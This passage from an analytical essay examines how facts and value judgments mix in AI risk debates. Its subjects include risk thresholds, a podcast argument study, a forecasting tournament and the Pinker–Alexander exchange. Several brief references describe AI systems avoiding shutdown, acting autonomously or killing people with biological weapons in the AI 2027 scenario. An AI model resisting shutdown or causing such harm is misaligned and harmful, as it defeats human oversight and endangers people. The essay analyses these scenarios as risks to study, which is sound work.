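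One remedy, suggested by the National Research Council's 1996 advice, is to ask people outside the field which harms they want assessed and to publish the reasons for leaving any out. The report would be longer or shallower, but readers could see whether a topic was missing because the evidence was thin, another body had covered it, or the organizers thought it less important.

### Who sets the limit for AI?

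Older dangerous industries often state acceptable risk as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

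These figures are value judgments, and deciding what is "reasonably practicable" requires another. But regulators publish the figures, so an engineer can work out whether a design meets the limit, and a citizen who thinks the limit is too loose knows which figure to dispute.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company might promise stronger protections once its model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues explain that capability stands in for risk in these thresholds, which mainly capture the possibility of harm and often leave out the circumstances that make it more or less likely.

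Those circumstances can matter a great deal. If one user in ten million would try to build a weapon, a company can expect 0.0001 attempts if it gives its model to 1,000 users, and 100 if it gives the same model to a billion. The model would cross the same capability threshold in both cases. Vetting the 1,000 users would widen the gap further. A limit on expected harm would distinguish the two releases, but it would require estimates that nobody can yet make with much confidence. That is a good reason to use capability thresholds for now, but the public can't learn from them how much risk the company is accepting on its behalf.

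Developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a baseline. The baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk keeps growing while each step looks small. If every model is 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth new model is about 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). If developers use a competitor's model as the baseline, the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone else. Choosing a baseline therefore partly means choosing how much risk to allow.

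OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm more specifically than many such documents do, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outsiders can check whether an outcome meets that definition of harm, but the framework sets no number for "sufficiently", so OpenAI, which estimates the risk and profits from the release, also decides how much risk is acceptable.

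A common rule for all the companies would not by itself change this. Suppose they agreed on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and promised to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Calling safeguards "adequate" mixes fact and value judgment, so someone would still have to decide whether stopping 99.9% of attempts to steal a model is good enough. A better measure of the model's abilities would not answer that. If the companies decided it among themselves, the people who would bear most of the danger would have no say.

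Denver's procedure suggests a way to divide the work. A public body would decide which harms matter and the highest probability of each that it would accept. Testers who don't work for the developer would estimate the probabilities, and a regulator would compare the estimates with those limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for involving the public, including panels of people with different interests. Panel members could disagree about the limits and still accept the same test results.

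There are obstacles to this. Companies may have to keep details of a weapon or a security flaw secret, and people find it hard to think about a chance of one in a million. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, do not show up in tests of a model's performance. Experts can make small probabilities easier to understand by restating them as expected frequencies, such as "one such attack every 50 years". Secrecy is harder to overcome, but it applies mainly to the evidence. A government can publish the probability of disaster it is willing to accept without revealing how to cause one.

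### Does openness about values cost trust?

Scientists who admit to making value judgments may fear that people will stop believing them. Roussos traces one version of this worry to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who argued in 1898 that science could guide a democracy only if the public trusted it, and that the public would trust it only if scientists sought nothing but the truth. Part of this argument is a causal claim that researchers can test.

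Kevin Elliott and colleagues ran two online experiments in 2017 about a hypothetical scientist who studied bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. The scientist assessed the evidence on its health effects in one experiment and recommended a policy in the other. Some participants read a version in which the scientist disclosed personal values, and others read a version in which the scientist did not. Disclosing values tended to lower the scientist's credibility, but the effect depended on whether the participant shared those values, whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values, and whether the scientist was recommending a policy. The researchers called their evidence preliminary.

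In a 2022 replication by Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato, participants trusted a scientist who put public health first more than one who put economic growth first. People may react less to a scientist having values than to the motives they infer from those values. Both studies used brief descriptions of an invented person and a single chemical, so they provide little evidence about trust in an adviser the public has known for years.

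Senja Post and Nils Bienzeisler examined a different kind of openness, in which scientists keep what the evidence shows apart from what politicians should do. They contrasted Pielke's honest broker with an "epistocrat", who wants knowledge to decide policy, and found that disentangling science from politics can reduce distrust. This fits the complaint that when someone says "the science requires masks", opponents can object only by rejecting the science. It is also compatible with the results of Elliott and colleagues, because separating evidence from policy is different from disclosing personal values. A scientist who says "this is the evidence, and the choice is yours" does only the first, and one who says "I care most about public health" does only the second.

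The largest recent survey of public trust in scientists, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, covered 71,922 people in 68 countries. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is moderately high. About 83% of respondents thought scientists should communicate with the public about science, and 52% thought they should be more involved in making policy. The survey did not test what happens when scientists disclose their values, and "more involved" could mean anything from laying out the options to making the decision.

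None of this evidence concerns advice about AI in particular. A small loss of trust would not justify hiding a value judgment, and some of the trust an adviser loses by disclosing one may have depended on people not knowing about it. Advisers can limit the loss by giving the finding first and the judgment separately, so that a reader who rejects the judgment can still use the finding.

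## Checking the result, and where AI disagreements lie

Advisers can give the finding first and the judgment separately only if they have told the two apart correctly. People who analyze arguments make mistakes, so somebody has to check their work. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues is the largest analysis of this kind for AI risk. It also examines whether people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about facts or about values, which single examples can't settle.

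### How three language models took the arguments apart

The September 2026 version covers all but two of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task independently. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and decided on the final version. These were the tasks:

1. Summarize what each guest said about AI's risks and its effects on people, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
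2. List the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. Label every premise as a definition, present fact, forecast, causal claim or evaluation, and mark whether the guest stated it or the models inferred it.
3. Sort the conclusions by topic, and label each as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. Pair optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on the same topic, and ask whether one person could hold both. If so, the two don't disagree.
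5. In the remaining pairs, find the claims that contradict each other, and work out which contradictions are roots. A root does not depend on any other contradiction, while the rest would disappear if the speakers settled the root they depend on.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, told Fridman that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy said that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence. The models found seven contradictions between their views, but only three were roots. These were whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's long record of inventing countermeasures is evidence about a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four, such as the one over whether engineers can reliably build obedience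 into an AI system, depended on how gradual progress will be.

People checked only part of this work. Two doctoral students extracted the arguments from thirty randomly chosen summaries themselves, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In the output from November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In the output from June 2026, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented.

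That is a good result for the second task, but it has limits. The students used the same thirty summaries both times, so the June review was not a fresh test. The models also found nearly twice as many arguments in June as in November, so where one argument ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. The students worked from model-written summaries, not from the interviews. They also did not review the comparisons between guests, for which Koçak and colleagues report only how often the models agreed with one another.

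### What the guests disagreed about

Koçak and colleagues compared the two sides on three topics: existential risk, jobs, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

| Share of root disagreements | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluations | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% (of all disagreements, not only roots) |

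Most of the remainder concerned definitions.

Guests on a technology podcast talk more about facts than about values, which would lower the figure in the bottom row regardless of their views. To allow for this, Koçak and colleagues compared each premise type's share of the roots with its share of all premises. On existential risk, evaluations made up 16.6% of the premises but only 11.1% of the roots, while forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the roots. So the guests disagreed about values less than one would expect from how often they discussed them, and about the future much more. Optimists and pessimists also used a similar mix of premises on any given topic, which counts against the stereotype that one side argues from forecasts and the other from values.

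The disagreement over AI companionship, by contrast, was entirely about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest Kuyda's measurements but held that real human interaction is preferable. A larger trial of chatbots and loneliness would therefore not settle their disagreement.

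The 33.4% figure is uncertain, however, because the companionship debate had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Evaluations were 7.8 percentage points more common among the disagreements than among the premises, but the 95% interval runs from 4.8 points less common to 20.6 points more common. Only about a quarter of the opposing pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk. Many optimists and pessimists about AI companions could accept each other's conclusions because they are talking about different things.

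### Eight weeks of arguing about the odds

The podcast guests never answered one another. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who disagreed about AI argue directly, and it published the results in 2024. Eleven participants were specialists worried about AI, recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were skeptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of forecasting on ordinary questions. Over eight weeks, they read, made forecasts and talked. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

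Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe without evaluative words, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
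| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The arguments may have had even less effect than the table suggests. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said one reason was the new attention to AI from politicians and the public after GPT-4 was released. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

The participants also searched for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could operate on their own in the outside world, including by avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical skeptic by only about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

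The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The skeptics gave a median of 30%, and the worried participants 40%, for a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years that included huge falls in population or well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would far surpass people and whether it could kill everyone. They also disagreed about how to reason. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

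Whether the remaining gap matters for a decision depends on values. By the threshold rule, acting on a 20% danger makes sense for anyone who thinks missing it would be more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.12%, missing it would have to be more than about 830 times as bad. Ana, whose ratio is nine, would act on the worried group's estimate but not on the skeptics', so her decision depends on which estimate is right. Someone who counts unborn generations might put the ratio in the thousands and act on either estimate. One skeptic held a view of this kind and thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

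### Do values matter so little?

Koçak and colleagues conclude that disagreements about AI risk "are not primarily moral conflicts". They limit the claim to what people said in their collection of interviews and do not guess at anyone's private reasons. There are several reasons to doubt that the public debate could therefore do without its arguments about values.

Fridman invites many scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs as guests, but few people whom a hiring algorithm has rejected. The comparison with the mix of premises corrects for guests who rarely discuss values, but it can't correct for a question that nobody raised, such as whether AI companies needed the public's consent.

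Many of the conclusions are also predictions, which don't need value judgments as premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy were arguing about whether people can control AI, so they unsurprisingly disagreed about how AI works. They agreed that extinction would be unacceptable, but we can infer little from their agreement about what either would give up to avoid it. In the argument about the pause, two people agreed on every probability and wanted to prevent extinction, but they chose opposite policies because one minded the delay more.

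The comparison between Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio supports this explanation. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Dalio's conclusion also included a recommendation that governments treat the displacement of workers as an emergency. Two of the four roots in this comparison were evaluative. One was whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms. A single pair can't prove the explanation, but anyone with the study's data could test it by sorting all the conclusions into predictions and recommendations and checking whether evaluative roots are more common among the recommendations.

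Counting roots also treats them all as equally important. A typical pair on existential risk had fewer than two roots, and one difference over values can reverse a decision that several differences over facts would not change. A share of 11.1% therefore doesn't mean that values account for a ninth of the disagreement.

The timing of the interviews may have raised the share of forecasts. Altman appeared on the podcast 313 episodes after Dalio. When the study pairs an early guest with a recent one, the two may expect different things from AI simply because one had seen more of it. Pairing only guests who spoke in the same year would help show how much this matters.

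Finally, the models may have missed differences in what the guests left unsaid. To make a guest's argument coherent, a model may need to add only the premise that extinction would be very bad. It would add the same premise for a guest who cares mainly about people now alive and for one who cares mainly about the next million years, so the two would appear to agree.

Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection about silence and give two replies. One is that their method infers unstated values, as it did for 42.5% of the evaluations, and some of these inferred values appear as disagreements, including one between Kuyda and Huberman. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the models counted only stated values, but it doesn't help if the values they inferred were too general.

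Their other reply is that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, who argued for weeks and had every chance to bring up their values, also turned out to differ mainly over forecasts and causes. This is weaker support than it seems, because the institute chose people for their differing probabilities, asked them to explain the difference, and did not require them to choose a policy. A group that disagreed about how many years of delay a safer AI is worth would have been a better test.

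A simple test could be to ask each participant which policy they favor, and then which they would favor if their opponent's probabilities were correct. If the worried participants would drop their demand for a pause at a probability of 0.12%, and the skeptics would accept one at 20%, the dispute over the pause is about facts. If they would keep their positions, more forecasting will not lead them to agree.

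### Where separations go wrong

Asking each side the same question, what it would want if its forecast were wrong, also shows when people have called a factual dispute "just values". A commentator might say that optimists about AI and jobs care about profits while pessimists care about workers, probably without having asked either side this question. Among the podcast guests, forecasts and causal claims made up about 86% of the root disagreements on jobs, and the main one was whether AI will create new work as earlier machines did.

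Others dismiss a claim by pointing to its author's ideology or interests. When AI companies' warnings grew more urgent in 2026, some critics called them a plot to raise share prices, distract people from present harms or shut out smaller competitors. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known bloggers on AI risk, disputes this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of whom had no company affiliation. More than half of those surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are not merely a sales trick, though it can't establish that they are correct.

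A speaker's interests affect how strongly their warning counts as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a danger has a starting probability of 10%, and a company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, so the company's warning raises the probability only to about 11%. If an independent expert would warn 60% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the expert's warning raises the probability to 25%. The company's warning is still weak evidence of danger, so its self-interest is no reason to treat the warning as evidence of safety. If the company publishes test results that outsiders can repeat, its motives hardly matter.

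People also tend to examine only one side's motives. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the idea that warnings about AI are a paid influence campaign. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. If that funding doesn't refute the warnings, the industry's money doesn't refute the criticism of them either. Knowing who is paying is still useful when someone presents a flood of posts as a sign of public opinion.

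Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist skeptical of extinction claims, sets a better example. After Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee, warned on television that humanity might not exist in five years, some people attacked him as a political operative or a junior employee. Marcus rejects both attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for over two years, so Marcus trusts his account of what people at the companies commonly think. Marcus considers other things Coxon said speculative or outside Coxon's expertise, and tells viewers not to worry about extinction by 2030.

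Another fault is false precision. Shermer (2026), introducing an interview with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, asks where "precise-sounding estimates of our odds of extinction" come from. Some come from multiplying guesses. Carlsmith's six estimates multiply to 5.1%. If each were 10 percentage points lower, the product would be 1.6%. If each were 10 points higher, with the last capped at 100% because it started at 95%, the product would be 12.7%. The decimal place in 5.1% comes from the multiplication, not from evidence. A writer can avoid this by giving the range and checking whether the decision would be the same at both ends.

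Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when someone splits an argument too finely. If each of six premises has a probability of 90% given the earlier ones, their joint probability is 53%. A critic who splits each premise in two and gives every half 90% will get 28%, although the argument has not changed. The probabilities of the two halves of a 90% premise have to multiply to 90%, such as about 95% each. Splitting can also change the argument's meaning. If an author objects that nobody may gamble with other people's lives, a critic who turns this into twelve estimates of probability and damage is no longer discussing the author's argument.

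### Three checks

The best check on a reconstruction is to ask the author whether they accept it. If the analyst can't reach the author, they can look for a passage where the author affirms or rejects an added premise. Authors may reject a reconstruction just because it makes their argument look weak, so a rejection is most useful when it comes with a correction.

It also helps to have two people label the premises separately, but a raw count of their agreement can flatter them. Suppose each reader labels 50 premises as factual or evaluative, each calls 40 of them factual, and they agree on 40 labels, or 80%. If they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would have expected to agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

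**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The readers agree on only 5 of the 15 premises that either of them called evaluative. They should go back to the other 10, some of which are probably mixed claims.

Two language models may have learned the same habits from similar text, so they are not quite equivalent to two independent analysts. Even careful people need rules for ambiguous cases. Koçak and colleagues decided to count disputes about what makes good evidence as evaluative. Their models likewise labeled Marc Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof an evaluation, though the demand also depends on how unlikely the danger was to begin with.

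The last check is to apply the same rule to the opposing text. An analyst who marks every unstated premise in a warning about AI should do the same with the replies to it. Ideally, a second person applies the rule without knowing which side the analyst favors.

### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and instead set out four arguments against the doomsday scenarios. Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker published a much longer answer on 23 November.

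Pinker and Alexander would each reject the other's account of his argument. Pinker objects that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that leads up to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Alexander says his argument doesn't require omniscience. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. Pinker added the premise of omniscience, and the argument works without it.

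Alexander describes Pinker as having thought at every stage that AI was unlikely to get any smarter. Part of Alexander's evidence is strong. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two, and GPT-4 soon solved them. But Alexander also quotes Pinker's 2023 remark that "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and a person can doubt exponential improvement while still expecting substantial improvement.

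With the added premises removed, it is easier to see what Alexander and Pinker disagree about. Even if each model is better than the last, AI might never surpass people, because the improvements could shrink toward a limit. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this just before AI reaches the human level. AI's recent record in mathematics makes his forecast more convincing. But the forecast is only about ability, and to argue from it to human extinction he needs further premises about what such systems would do and whether anyone could stop them. Pinker's other point, that any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting, bears on those further premises, so Alexander can be right that AI will surpass people without having answered Pinker. If a superintelligence had to wait months for the results of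 its experiments, people would have more time to notice what it was doing.

A third reader, Robbins (2026), has already tried to identify where Alexander and Pinker disagree. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, concludes that both men think AI is dangerous, want it regulated and don't want it banned, so they disagree only about the nature of the machine. That would fit the pattern in the podcast study, but Robbins also mentions two differences that don't fit. Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails, so his opposition to a ban is conditional. He also takes the possibility of suffering in AI systems seriously, while Pinker calls that concern "depraved". Whether AI can suffer is a factual question, though a very hard one, but calling the concern depraved is a value judgment. A second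 analyst might reasonably list one value dispute that Robbins's verdict leaves out.

The same rule can be applied to both men's remarks about people. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or repeating, that people who worry about AI are only scared because they are male, and that they can't be trusted because they live unconventionally. Pinker replied that he had attacked only ideas, not people. Yet in a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of two other movements. He meant the habit of piling one dubious assumption on another. That criticism is fair, and a reader can test it by writing out the premises, but the aside about membership adds nothing to it. Alexander calls Pinker's writing "dishonorable" and looks forward to watching him squirm, but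 he at least keeps these remarks separate from his answers to the four arguments, so a reader can skip them.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins, Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, nobody has shown how to derive them from evidence. But Alexander's range is too wide to imply precision, and Pinker is also judging probability when he calls most of the scenarios "preposterous". That word is harder to check than a number, because a reader can't tell whether it means one in a hundred or one in a million.

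Pinker also opens with the most vivid ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In that ending, an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now", though he adds that their medians were somewhat later. In the passage he quotes, the killing takes place in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the date of something before the extinction. The most likely year can also have a probability below 50%, just as the most likely cause of death can. Alexander's one-in-five to one-in-three estimate covers every way in which AI might cause extinction, so showing that this story is far-fetched would not refute it.

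Pinker wrote in September that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not persuading an audience. His point about experiments could supply such a prediction. He and Alexander could each estimate the chance that, by the end of 2029, an AI system will design a drug that succeeds in its first clinical trial after fewer than ten laboratory experiments. If Pinker believes that learning about the world depends on slow observation, he should give a much lower figure than Alexander.
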